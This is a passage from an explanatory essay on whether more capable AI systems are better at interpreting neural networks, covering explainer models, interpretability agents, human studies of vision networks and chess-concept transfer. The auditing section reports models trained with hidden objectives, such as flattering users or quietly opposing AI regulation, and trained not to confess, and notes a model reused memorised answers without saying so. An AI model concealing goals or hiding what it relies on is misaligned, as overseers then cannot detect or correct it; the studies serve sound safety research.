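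"Privileged access" is also a misleading name for the advantage, because every explainer received the same numbers. The target's copy did better because its weights were already adapted to using those numbers, which is closer to prior knowledge than to access. Similarly, someone who grew up with a dialect, or a neighbour from the next village, can read a letter in it more easily than a cleverer foreigner with a dictionary.

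The rate of learning fits this explanation. With 1,024 training features per layer, less than 1% of the total, Llama-3.1-8B had already reached 71% of its final score from the judge. Qwen3-8B, whose final score was lower, had reached only 35% of it. Qwen had to learn how Llama represents things as well as how to put them into words.

### Was it a fair test of the larger model?

The 70B model represents each token with 8,192 numbers, so it can't use the target's 4,096 directly. For each layer, Li and colleagues added a table of about 34 million numbers that converts the target's list into one of the right length. In the first version, the table started with random numbers, and the explainer had to learn it along with the task. In the second, the team first ran both models on the same texts and adjusted the table to bring the target's converted activations as close as possible to the 70B model's.

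This change raised the judge's score from 63.9 to 74.1 and made the score on full activations 2.7 times as high. The explainer had the same capacity, the same prior training and the same information about the target in both versions, and only the format of that information differed. This is good evidence that the 70B model's difficulty came largely from the format. It also means that 74.1 and 33.8 are not upper limits. The table can only take weighted sums, and a more flexible translation might raise the scores further. (Qwen3-8B got only the random kind, so it might also have done better with more help.)

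The tuning method differed too. The team trained all the weights of the other explainers, but for the 70B model it used a lighter method that freezes the weights and learns a small correction to them. The first two rows of the table show that the 8B model did no worse with the lighter method. This is only partly reassuring, because the 8B model had no translation to learn. For the 70B model, the lighter method limited how far training could change the translation, which may be why the model did so much worse from a random start.

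The labels are a third problem. Li and colleagues reviewed 100 answers that had received no credit from the judge, and attributed about 44% to poor labels and only about 27% to clear mistakes by the explainer. One feature was active on phrases like "rather than". The library labeled it as technical terms about computing, but the trained explainer correctly wrote that it marks comparisons or contrasts. The judge gives no credit for correcting the library, so an explainer with more insight could lose points for being more accurate than the label.

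The simulator score avoids some of this because it compares a description with real activations. On the held-out features, the library's labels scored 43.3, while the model that had learned from them scored 45.1. The 70B model with the pre-trained translation scored 45.2, level with the target. So the larger model's disadvantage on ordinary features disappears when the library isn't the standard, but the gap on full activations remains. The simulator had also learned from the library's labels, however, and may share some of their tendencies.

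The results show that a model nearly nine times as large gained nothing from its size when it had to read another network's activations through a rough translation. They don't show that more capacity is useless. The 70B model is far weaker than the best models of 2026, and a much more capable mind might build a better translation for itself. But building one would be an extra step that models closely related to the target can skip.

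### Predicting what would change an answer

In the other two tasks, the explainer predicts the effect of changing the target's activations or input. In activation patching, Li and colleagues have the target complete "Paris is the capital of" from a short list of answers. They then replace its activations at one token, in a quarter of its layers, with activations from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer has to predict whether the answer changes and, if so, to what. In input ablation, the target answers a multiple-choice question that comes with a hint, such as "The answer is B". The explainer has to predict what the target would answer without the hint.

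For these tasks, the team used only Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and had each model explain both itself and the other. The table gives the percentage of completely correct predictions.

| Task | Target | Explained by itself | Explained by the other model | Explained by itself, without training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Activation patching | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 41.7 | 3.2 |
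| Input ablation | Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |
| Input ablation | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8 | 56.7 | 8.1 |

Each model predicts itself better than the other model predicts it. Li and colleagues consider Qwen the stronger explainer overall in the hint task, but it still did worse than Llama when Llama was the target. The last column supports Schliesser's remark that being the network doesn't help a model understand it. Before training, Qwen predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, although the team had arranged for this to happen in about half.

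It is less clear that the trained models were drawing on knowledge of their own internal workings. In the hint task, the explainer doesn't receive any activations. To say what the target would have answered without the hint, a copy of the target can simply try the question, much as a person could. It will often give the target's answer because it has the same knowledge and makes the same mistakes. Li and colleagues note that the task resembles those in earlier work on whether models can predict their own outputs.

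Patching involves activations, but seeing them improved the explainers' predictions only a little. When the team trained versions of the explainers that never saw the inserted activation, Qwen's accuracy on itself fell only from 64.0% to 59.9%, and Llama's from 48.6% to 45.2%. Even without the activation, each model predicted itself better than the other model did with it. Most of the advantage probably came from familiarity with how the target tends to answer.

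Both tasks are thus closer to prediction than to explanation. Anyone who has the target can get a perfect answer by making the change and running the target again. A trained explainer is useful when that would take too long, but Li and colleagues recommend checking its answers against direct experiments when the stakes are high.

### What a label leaves out

A perfect score on feature descriptions would still leave most of the network unexplained. A description gives the inputs that activate a feature, but not how earlier layers compute the feature or what later layers do with it. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The network might use it to capitalize the next word or to count sentences, and "full stops" would be an accurate label in either case. In the addition network, someone could correctly label each neuron with its frequency and never discover that the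 network adds by rotating around a circle.

A label can also be wrong in ways the test texts don't reveal. OpenAI warned that even its high-scoring descriptions captured only a correlation, which might fail on unusual text. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, imagine a network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays. A researcher labels one of its neurons "lung opacity", but the neuron responds to markings that one hospital puts on its images. If that hospital treats most of the pneumonia cases in the test set, the two descriptions predict nearly the same activations. A stronger explainer with the same images might think of both, but it would need other images to choose between them. Yan and colleagues therefore propose repeating the labelling on many resampled sets of images and reporting every label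 that remains plausible.

A harder test of capacity would be to give explainers a network's weights and ask what the network computes. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes a study in which Rikiya Takehi and colleagues did this with small networks, written out as text full of decimal numbers. They found that leading language models, GPT-6 Astra in particular, could interpret the weights and change them. This supports 1a3orn's view for networks small enough to write out. Willison then tried one of the examples on Qwen 3.8 27B, a much smaller model that runs on his laptop, and it succeeded too. For that network, the explainer didn't need to be among the most capable models, though one example can't show how the ability grows with the explainer's strength.

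## AI agents set to work as interpretability researchers

An interpretability agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools for reading a network's activations, altering them and running the network on new inputs. These tools give it much the same access as a human researcher and let it choose its own evidence, whereas the explainers that labelled neurons and features had to work with excerpts that a fixed procedure chose. Comparing agents built on weaker and stronger models is therefore a better test of capacity than comparing explainers.

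Most of these agents are given a circuit that people or an automatic search has already located, and must work out what each component does. The components are usually attention heads, which move information between tokens, and layers of neurons, which process each token separately.

### How an agent explains one component

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent called HyVE. One of the networks it studies is a two-layer transformer that reads a row of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that were x. For "c, x, a" the transformer should output 0, 1/2 and 1/3. HyVE isn't told this rule, but gets five examples of inputs and outputs and the names of two components, the first of which is a layer of neurons.

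1. Observe. The agent writes and runs code that records the layer's output for different letters. The output for x is about 2.65 away from the outputs for other letters, which differ from each other by only 0.04 to 0.07.
2. Hypothesise. It proposes that the layer detects whether the current letter is x.
3. Intervene. It runs the network on an x, but replaces the layer's output with the output for a c. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now count the x as a c.
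4. Score. The replacement has about 97% of the effect that the hypothesis predicts, and the reverse replacement has about 99%.
5. Revise or move on. This result supports the hypothesis, so the agent turns to the next component. After a failed test it would have proposed something else, up to three hypotheses in all.

At the end, the agent labels each component with one of five roles, describes it briefly, and infers the whole network's task.

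Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on ten components that Llama-3-8B might use for sums of the form A + B + C. One attention head attended mostly to C. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, guessed that this head was the main route by which C reached the position where the model answers, but disabling the head didn't reduce accuracy at all. The agent then guessed that the head was a backup, and tested this by disabling two other heads as well. With those two disabled, losing the first head caused a large further drop in accuracy. An explainer that only saw excerpts could hardly have discovered this, because the head makes no difference until the other two are disabled.

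### Four models on the same 84 circuits

Khan and colleagues made their main comparison on 84 small transformers with 163 components in total. The transformers came from an earlier benchmark, where each network was trained to carry out the steps of a short program, for a task such as counting or sorting, in known components. The programs therefore show what each component does, and the language models being tested are unlikely to have read about these circuits. The team ran HyVE on models from three leading companies and on Qwen-3-Coder-30B, a weaker model that researchers can run on their own hardware.

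| Measure | Qwen-3-Coder-30B | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role labels | 67% | 74% | 79% | 76% |
| Quality of component descriptions (out of 100) | 25 | 46 | 58 | 59 |
| Correct descriptions of the task | 25% | 63% | 75% | 83% |
| Code that ran without errors | 62% | 52% | 93% | 80% |

Capacity clearly made a difference. With the same targets and access, the three stronger models scored about twice as high as Qwen on component descriptions and about three times as high on tasks. The gap was smaller on role labels, but those are easy to guess. Attention heads can have only two of the five roles and neuron layers only the other three, so always choosing the most common role for each component type would be right 64% of the time.

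The three stronger models have no clear ranking, and they lost points in different places. On a sample of 17 components, nearly all their hypotheses followed from what they had observed, compared with 41% of Qwen's. Designing a good test was harder. In the letter-counting network, one agent claimed that the second component looked mainly at the x's, but it looks equally at all the letters so far. One agent proposed disabling that component as a test, but this would damage the network's answers under either account, so it can't show which is right.

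Human raters judged GPT-5.4's test plans the soundest, but almost half its code failed to run. The agents confused the dimensions of tables of numbers, misused helper functions and forgot the extra token at the start of each text. Khan and colleagues think better software tools would prevent many of these failures without any change to the agents' reasoning. If so, some of the gap between models has little to do with how hard networks are to understand.

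When the team removed the testing stage, the share of tasks described correctly fell by 14 percentage points for Gemini, 10 for Claude, 3 for GPT-5.4 and 1 for Qwen, the weakest model. Gemini still got 69% of the tasks right without testing anything, because a model can often guess the task from the five examples of inputs and outputs. Claude Code, a general coding agent, identified as many tasks as HyVE on a sample of 31 circuits when both used the same Claude model. It altered the network's activations in only 15 of the 31 cases, and in four it never loaded the network. The task score therefore partly measures skill at working out a rule from example numbers.

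The models ranked differently on Llama-3-8B. Human raters judged eight of Claude's ten component descriptions correct and two partly correct. GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right, while Gemini, which had described the most tasks correctly on the small circuits, got one right and seven wrong. The team had deliberately included components whose output resembles the answer but which Llama doesn't need to produce it, and Gemini often mistook them for causes. Ten components are too few to rank the models, but they show that a high score on small circuits may not carry over to an ordinary language model.

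### Four chances to beat the first label

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, applied a similar loop to features in Gemma 2 models. After a language model labels a feature in the usual way, an agent running on the same model writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, runs Gemma on them, and rewrites the label based on where it failed. It does this up to four times. The method then ranks the first label and all the revisions on seven measures, such as how well the label separates the two sets of texts.

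| Model | First label ranked best | A revised label ranked best | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 37% | 64% | 1,600 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21% | 79% | 300 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 17% | 83% | 60 |

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando conclude that revision consistently improves on the first attempt and that more capable models gain more from it. But each first label competes against four revisions, so one of the revisions would come top 80% of the time even if all five labels were equally good. Gemini's and Claude's revisions came top at close to that rate, and GPT-4o mini's did so much less often. Claude's first label won for 17% of features and its four revisions for 17%, 22%, 22% and 23%, all close to the 20% expected by chance.

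Some revisions did improve the labels. One first label described a feature as expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, but the agent found that what mattered was informal French phrasing. The overall percentages don't show how common such cases are. They also compare each model's revised labels only with its own first labels, so they don't show whether Claude's labels were better than GPT-4o mini's. The most they suggest about capacity is that the weakest model's revisions often made its labels worse.

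### Answers an agent may already know

One way to grade an agent is to give it a circuit that people have already explained and see whether it reaches the same explanation. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* with six published analyses, the largest covering 64 attention heads in LLaMA-7B. Their agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1 and used its tools about 14 times per component. GPT-5 then judged which of the experts' descriptions each of the agent's explanations matched.

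The agent looked competitive with the experts, but so did a one-shot version, in which the same model received a fixed set of experimental results and answered once. Letting the model choose its own experiments did not raise its score, perhaps because the experiments added little or because the grading did not measure what they added.

Haklay and colleagues found a reason to distrust the scores for the best-known of the six circuits, which completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. When they asked Claude about this circuit, it listed the heads by layer and number and described what each one does. GPT-5, the judge, had also memorised parts of the published account. Claude had not mentioned recognising the task while working on it, and most of its explanations didn't use the published terms, so a reader of its reports could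 easily have missed that it already had this information. Claude had no such list for other circuits, but it could often guess a plausible mechanism from the task alone.

The team mixed the experimental results with shuffled ones to find out how much Claude relied on memory. Claude's accuracy hardly changed until more than 70% of the mixture was noise, and then it fell sharply. Memory alone can't explain that fall. The steady scores before it could mean either that Claude remembered the answer or that it was good at finding the pattern in noisy data.

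The experts' answers can be wrong too. A published analysis describes one attention head in the small model Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so the team checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them. An agent loses points for reporting such a discrepancy.

Haklay and colleagues therefore devised a test that needs no expert answers. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. They measured the effect of each exchange and scored proposed groupings by how well they put interchangeable heads together. Scores run from −1 to 1, and higher is better.

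| Circuit | Random groups | Experts | Agent, average | Agent, best run | One-shot, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name (GPT-2 Small) | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| Choosing the right name (Pythia-160M) | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Tracking which box holds what | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

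The experts' groups scored higher than the agent's average on every circuit, though only slightly higher for coloured objects. The agent's best run scored higher than the experts on three of the five circuits, but it was picked from about fifteen runs using the same score. On the largest circuit, in LLaMA-7B, even the best run scored far lower than the experts.

AI judges may also prefer text from their own model family. Khan and colleagues had both GPT-5.4 and Gemini score every answer and kept the lower score. Each judge rated its own model's task descriptions five or six points higher than the other judge did, but both ranked the four models in the same order. Two people who didn't know which model had written each answer also largely agreed with the combined scores. The bias seems too small to have changed the result here, but a study with a single AI judge couldn't check for it by comparing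 judges.

### Finding a goal that someone has hidden

Researchers can make sure there is a known answer by planting something in a model for others to find. Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams of researchers to discover it. Three teams had the model and its training data, and all three found the objective, for example by finding features that were highly active on the part of the data that revealed it. The fourth team could only talk to the model and didn't find the objective. The outcome seems to have depended on access, though four teams are a small sample.

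In July 2025, Anthropic gave the same challenge to an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, the agent used the tools and came to suspect that the model recommends bottled water too often, then confirmed this by asking the model questions. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, often failing because it fixed on an early idea. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. The underlying model was no more intelligent than before, and at least one of four independent attempts would succeed 43% of the time, so the gain may come mostly from trying repeatedly.

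Anthropic reported that the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to winning. But it had developed the agent on this same challenge, which may have made the agent and its tools look better than they would elsewhere.

A broader test gave less favourable results for the tools. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly opposing AI regulation, and trained them not to confess. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could make up to ten guesses each time, and succeeded if any of them was right.

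With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded about 37% of the time. The best tools raised this to over 50% by having another AI write a wide variety of prompts for the model, without looking inside it. For example, one model gave glowing feedback only to Anthropic's researchers. When the tool had this model invent messages from users, some of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent saw how differently the model treated them.

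Interpretability tools were sometimes decisive. For some of the models that opposed AI regulation, chat never exposed the behaviour, but a list of the most active features included several about regulation and oversight, so the agent knew where to look. More often, a tool produced good evidence but the agent failed to benefit from it. Agents used a tool five or ten times and then went back to chatting, followed up misleading signals, or saw the planted behaviour and took it for a harmless quirk. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap.

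In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had agents predict how editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that only read the conversation.

Extra access therefore helps only those who can use it. That fits the HyVE results, in which stronger models gained most from being able to run experiments, and it suggests that a more capable agent would get more out of the same tools. But in *AuditBench*, some targets were harder to audit than others even with the same agent and tools. A planted behaviour was much easier to find if the model had learned it from invented documents than from example conversations. Models were also substantially harder to audit after one method of training them not to confess than after another.

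### How the agents compare with people

Human researchers don't set a very high standard for AI agents to match. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it. Nobody has come close to fully explaining a large language model, but by 2026 researchers had explained a number of specific mechanisms, including attention heads that continue a repeated pattern, the circuit that chooses between the names Mary and John, and addition in small networks. Since 2024 they have also been able to extract features from models with billions of weights. The survey lists several problems with these features, including some that never activate, duplicates, and some that change when researchers repeat the extraction from a different random start. It warns that models may reason in ways nobody can yet trace and that deception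 may go unnoticed. It also says it is unclear whether current methods can deal with the dangerous failures that ordinary testing misses.

Agents already work much faster and more cheaply than people do. HyVE's attempt at all 84 circuits cost between $34 and $148, depending on which company's model it used. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system also searched a network whose makers had spent about a day finding four neurons that handle quotation marks in computer code. It found two of the four in under two minutes. (One of the others responds to both kinds of quotation mark, so a search for differences between the two kinds would miss it.)

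Given a circuit that people have located, an AI agent can often describe the parts about as well as the published analysis does, and it occasionally catches an error. But it groups the parts less coherently than experts do, and a single agent is much less likely to find a hidden objective than human teams with similar access were. None of these studies shows an agent explaining a mechanism that people had tried and failed to explain.

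Part of the reason may be that interpretability researchers can rarely confirm that an answer is right. Anthropic has also had Claude autonomously train models to do better on public benchmarks, some of which measure failures such as deception. A benchmark gives every attempt a score, so an agent can try many things and keep what works. An agent that explains a circuit has no such score unless someone planted the answer or already knows it. An AI could therefore match people at research with quick feedback and still do worse at interpretability. People lack the feedback too, but experienced researchers may have learned better which explanations to distrust.

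AIs that do well at other research have not yet shown that they can outperform people at interpretability, and they still fall short on the harder tasks. This may no longer be true of the strongest models, since none of these agents ran on GPT-6 Astra, which did well at reading the weights of small networks. ARC's network of 432 weights would be a good test for GPT-6 Astra, because no published explanation exists for it to recall and anyone can check its estimate of the network's accuracy.

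## The same people reading smaller and larger networks

Studies with weaker and stronger explainers keep the network fixed and vary the reader. Researchers have also done the reverse, giving people from one pool the same test on many different image-recognition networks. If the difficulty depended only on the reader, these people should find every network about equally hard.

### Nine networks and 1,900 people

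Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, asked whether image networks had become easier to understand as they grew. They had two reasons to expect this. A larger network has more neurons, so it has less need for superposition. Networks trained on more images also make decisions more like people's, perhaps because they rely on features that people would recognise.

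They compared nine networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million weights to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. The team drew about 84 units at random from each network. A unit is a neuron or a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of an image. Participants saw nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it least. They then chose which of two new images activates it more, so guessing would be right half the time.

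More than 1,900 people took part, and they chose correctly about 80% of the time whichever network they saw. Neither more weights nor more training images helped. The newest designs scored slightly worse than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old.

The 80% also overstates how well people understood any of the nine networks, because the new images were the most extreme in a large collection. When the team repeated the test on two of the networks with images from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, scores fell sharply. People could recognise the kind of image that activates a unit most, but they couldn't predict its behaviour much beyond that.

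The averages don't show that some units were much easier to understand than others, even within the same network. The difficulty therefore depended partly on the unit.

### Pointing at a feature and describing it

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in this test. A participant who sees corn among the inactive images can reject a new picture of corn without knowing what the unit responds to. To measure the effect, the team replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, the two networks compared here. In the original study, people scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on ViT-B/32. Measured from these baselines, they gained less on ResNet-50 than on ViT-B/32, 23 points against more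 than 26.

Their own test uses features from sparse autoencoders instead of single units, and it includes only features that matter to the network's decisions. Participants see images that activate a feature, with heat maps showing where it is active. Some then click where they expect the feature to be active in a new image, and others describe the feature in a sentence.

A click on a pixel of average activation scores 50, and a click on the most active pixel scores 100. If 70% of an image's pixels are below average, a click at the 85th percentile scores 75, because it is halfway from the 70th percentile to the 100th. One AI model measures how well the descriptions fit the images (unrelated text gets about 0.19), and another measures how closely different people's descriptions agree.

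The team analysed 13,400 answers from 377 participants about six networks. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B learned from labelled images. The other four are foundation models, which are trained on broad data for general use. CLIP and SigLIP learned to match images with text, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone.

| Network | Clicks | Fit of descriptions | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
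| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models did worse than ViT-B, which is about the same size. People felt most confident about DINOv2, although they were worst at locating its features and agreed least about what those features were. The size of ViT-B's lead depends on the method that draws the heat maps. When the team scored the same clicks with another method, ViT-B still came first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4.

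Only one pair of networks in the study differs mainly in size. The larger one, ViT-B, scored higher than ViT-S on clicks and agreement and tied with it on the fit of descriptions, so a larger network isn't always harder for people to read.

### Capability and readability

Colin and colleagues compared these scores with how well the six networks perform three visual tasks. The correlations with clicks, fit and agreement were −0.48, −0.60 and −0.48 for classifying images, and −0.54, −0.77 and −0.69 for dividing an image into objects and regions. They were close to zero for judging which parts of an image belong to the same object. None of the correlations was statistically significant, and the team concluded that capability and interpretability are largely independent.

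That conclusion is too strong for six networks. With so few, a correlation has to exceed about 0.8 to count as significant, so the study could easily have missed a real tendency for more capable networks to be harder to read. The six negative correlations also aren't independent of one another, since they all come from the same networks. The results do show that the more capable networks were not visibly easier to read.

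Locality was a much better predictor. A feature is local if it is active in one small part of an image, such as a dog's ear, and diffuse if its activity spreads over the whole scene. Networks with more local features scored higher on clicks, with a correlation of 0.91, and their descriptions fitted better too. DINOv3's training is designed to encourage local features, and people located DINOv3's features much better than DINOv2's. The two networks also differ in other ways, so this isn't a controlled experiment, but it suggests that the training method affects how readable a network is.

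Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may have developed "superhuman" features, which work well but don't match anything a person would notice. If so, the test partly measures how far a network's categories differ from ours, and a non-human reader might get different scores.

### A language model with named concepts

Colin and colleagues, like Zimmermann's team, tested networks that nobody had designed to be readable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes networks that the researchers' company, Guide Labs, built to be readable. The researchers had AI models tag millions of passages of text, grouped the tags into about 33,700 named concepts, and used the result to label more than a trillion tokens of training text. The largest network, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion weights.

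Most of Steerling is an ordinary transformer. Just before the output, where a language model holds a list of numbers h and turns it into a score for each possible token, Guide Labs inserted a concept module that splits h into three parts:

h = k + u + e

Here k is a weighted sum of vectors for the named concepts, u is the same for a much larger set of unnamed concepts that the network forms for itself, and e is whatever remains. The score of a token y is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, with weights w(y), so it splits in the same way:

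score(y) = k · w(y) + u · w(y) + e · w(y)

If the score for "goal" is 6, the module might attribute 4 of this to named concepts such as football, 1.5 to unnamed ones and 0.5 to the remainder. An engineer can also make the network write more about football by adding that concept's vector to its activations.

The three parts add up to h however badly the concepts describe it, because e is defined as h − k − u. Training therefore has to make the named concepts match the labels and keep the remainder small. Madsen and colleagues use four measures to check whether training succeeded.

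| Measure | What it checks | Does training aim at it? | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Does the network detect the concepts labelled in a passage? | Yes | 0.002 (lower is better) |
| Independence loss | Do named and unnamed concepts overlap? | Yes | 1.55 (lower is better) |
| Concept contribution | How much of a score comes from concepts and not the remainder? | Indirectly | 88% |
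| Concept alignment | Do the words that a concept promotes match its name? | No | 3.77 out of 5 |

The team trained smaller versions across a thousandfold range of computing power, and all four measures tended to improve with more computing power. This held both for models that predict the next token and for models that, like Steerling, fill in hidden tokens. Steerling came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so the design doesn't seem to reduce capability much.

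### Limits of the four measures

Guide Labs designed the network, the training targets and the measures, so the results show mainly that larger networks get better at what Guide Labs trained them to do. The measures also work only on models with a concept module, which ordinary language models don't have, so they can't show whether Steerling is easier to read than an ordinary model.

Concept loss and concept contribution are both hard to interpret. The concept loss is an average over all the named concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given passage. If a passage has eight of them, a model that gave every concept the same tiny probability would also score about 0.002. Concept contribution counts unnamed concepts as well as named ones, so a network could score 100% while using almost no named concepts. It also ignores whether a contribution is positive or negative. If named concepts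 add 10 to a token's score, unnamed ones subtract 10 and the remainder adds 1, the concept contribution is 95%, even though the concepts cancel out and the final score comes entirely from the remainder.

Concept alignment is the most informative of the four, because training doesn't aim at it directly. An AI judge rates how well a concept's name matches the words that the concept's vector promotes most. Alignment improved mainly with the amount of training text, and the number of weights mattered much less. A network trained on more text may therefore have clearer concepts, but this is weak evidence that a bigger network does.

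People rated how well some of the concept names fitted a list of words typical of the passages with that label. AI-written names scored 3.98 out of 5 on average, and names written by other people scored 3.50. This test covered only 34 concepts, and it measured how well the labels fitted, not whether anyone understood the network. The module also doesn't explain how the transformer beneath it, which holds about 96% of Steerling's weights, identifies a passage as being about football. Madsen and colleagues warn that they are not claiming the whole model is understandable.

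### The subject matter or the matrices

1a3orn, who sees inscrutability as a property of the mind and not of the thing it studies, also argued that language models are hard to read because of the domain they learn, not the matrices they consist of. Networks form representations that suit their domain. Image networks build up from detectors for lines and curves to detectors for eyes and faces. But people can write about anything that exists, might exist or couldn't exist, so a model that predicts all human text has to represent all of that. 1a3orn predicts that any other kind of model that matched a transformer at this would also be very hard to read at first.

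If that is right, there is little point in looking for a more readable replacement for matrices. 1a3orn adds that the known alternatives are worse. Networks modelled more closely on brains would fire at irregular times, and if their connections were physical parts instead of numbers in a file, even measuring one could be a major task.

Several replies under the post attributed more of the difficulty to the structure of networks. The commenter who had raised superposition also said that confused, untidy representations make networks harder to understand, whatever the subject. Another commenter imagined a huge team of programmers writing an equivalent of ChatGPT by hand, with a chess engine for chess, a rhyme checker for poetry and a long list of facts. If someone changed the line saying that penguins live in Antarctica to say Canada, penguins would turn up in the program's poems about Canada.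 The program would be enormously long and cover the same subject matter as a language model, but a person could read any part of it.

Nobody knows how to write such a program. 1a3orn answered a similar objection by saying that a readable version may exist even if nobody can find it. For example, many networks can be rewritten exactly as decision trees, but the trees may be gigantic, and a method that searched for them directly would probably never succeed.

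Other commenters wanted a modular design, with separate parts for knowledge, goals and choosing actions. 1a3orn agreed that this would help but expected limits, because cleverer animals seem to have more brain tissue without a fixed role. A commenter who had studied the brain disagreed, saying that people greatly overestimate how freely the cortex can reorganise itself.

The evidence favours the replies over the claim that the domain is nearly everything. ARC's 432-weight network has a trivial domain, yet most of the network remains unexplained. The addition network's task never changed, but the network had a short explanation only after it grokked. Zimmermann and colleagues compared networks of the same design trained on one million and 400 million images, and found no clear overall difference in how easy their units were to understand. This directly tests the effect of a broader domain,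 though only for single units and for images.

The case for modular design is weaker. Steerling was trained on the usual mixture of web pages, books, papers and code, yet its concept module shows how much each concept added to a token's score, which an ordinary model does not. But the module covers only the last step of the computation, and nobody has shown that a whole language model can be modular and just as capable as an ordinary one.

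1a3orn is still right that the domain sets a minimum for how complex a network must be. Steerling needed tens of thousands of named concepts and many more unnamed ones, and a tidier design would still have to represent penguins, chess and rhyme. One commenter proposed a reasonable compromise, that the subject sets the minimum and better training methods can bring a network closer to it. No one knows how far today's language models are above that minimum.

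### When the reader grows with the network

These results matter because as a mind becomes more capable, the networks it has to read may change too. When GPT-4 described GPT-2, it was reading a much weaker network. If each generation of AI instead has to read networks of its own generation, u and t in D(u, t) change together, and a more capable AI won't necessarily understand the networks it reads any better.

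Suppose a new AI works ten times as fast as its predecessor, and its network has ten times as many features. If it can study each feature separately, it needs the same time as its predecessor did. If it has to check how every pair of features interacts, there are about a hundred times as many pairs, so the work takes ten times as long. In that case, the new AI is better at interpretability but understands a smaller share of its own network in a given time. Greater insight could reverse this, for example by letting the AI identify pairs it can safely ignore. A design in which few features interact could also reverse it.

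The human scores don't show which of these will happen. A feature that baffles people may be easy to understand for an AI trained in a similar way to the network it is reading. Llama-3-8B, for example, described a close relative's features better than a much larger model did. The AI's makers can also choose a more readable design for the next network, although DINOv3 and Steerling are only early evidence of how much that would help.

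To find out whether AIs are getting better at understanding networks like themselves, researchers would have to test each generation of AIs on a network from that generation as well as on an old one such as GPT-2. Better descriptions of GPT-2 every year would show that the AIs were improving, but they might still understand each new generation of networks less well than the one before.

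## Grandmasters learning chess ideas from AlphaZero

People who can't interpret a network themselves may still be able to learn the ideas it uses, either by studying its behaviour or from a more capable mind that understands it. Chess is a good place to test this because programs have played better than any human for decades. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside a chess program for ideas that human players didn't have and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

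DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. Its neural network estimates who is winning and suggests promising moves, and a search then follows those moves and the likely replies several steps ahead. Although it learned without human games, AlphaZero has a good deal in common with human players. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the network's activations. Schut and colleagues wanted to find concepts in AlphaZero that people lack.

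### Ideas as directions in the network

The team represented each concept as a direction in the network's activations and used the search to find it. In any position, the search settles on a best line, which is a sequence of moves for both sides, and also explores worse lines. If AlphaZero prefers the best line because of some idea, that idea should be more strongly present along it. Let z⁺(t) be the activations after t moves of the best line, and z⁻(t) those after t moves of a worse one. The team looked for the direction v with

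the smallest Σ|vᵢ| such that v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t.

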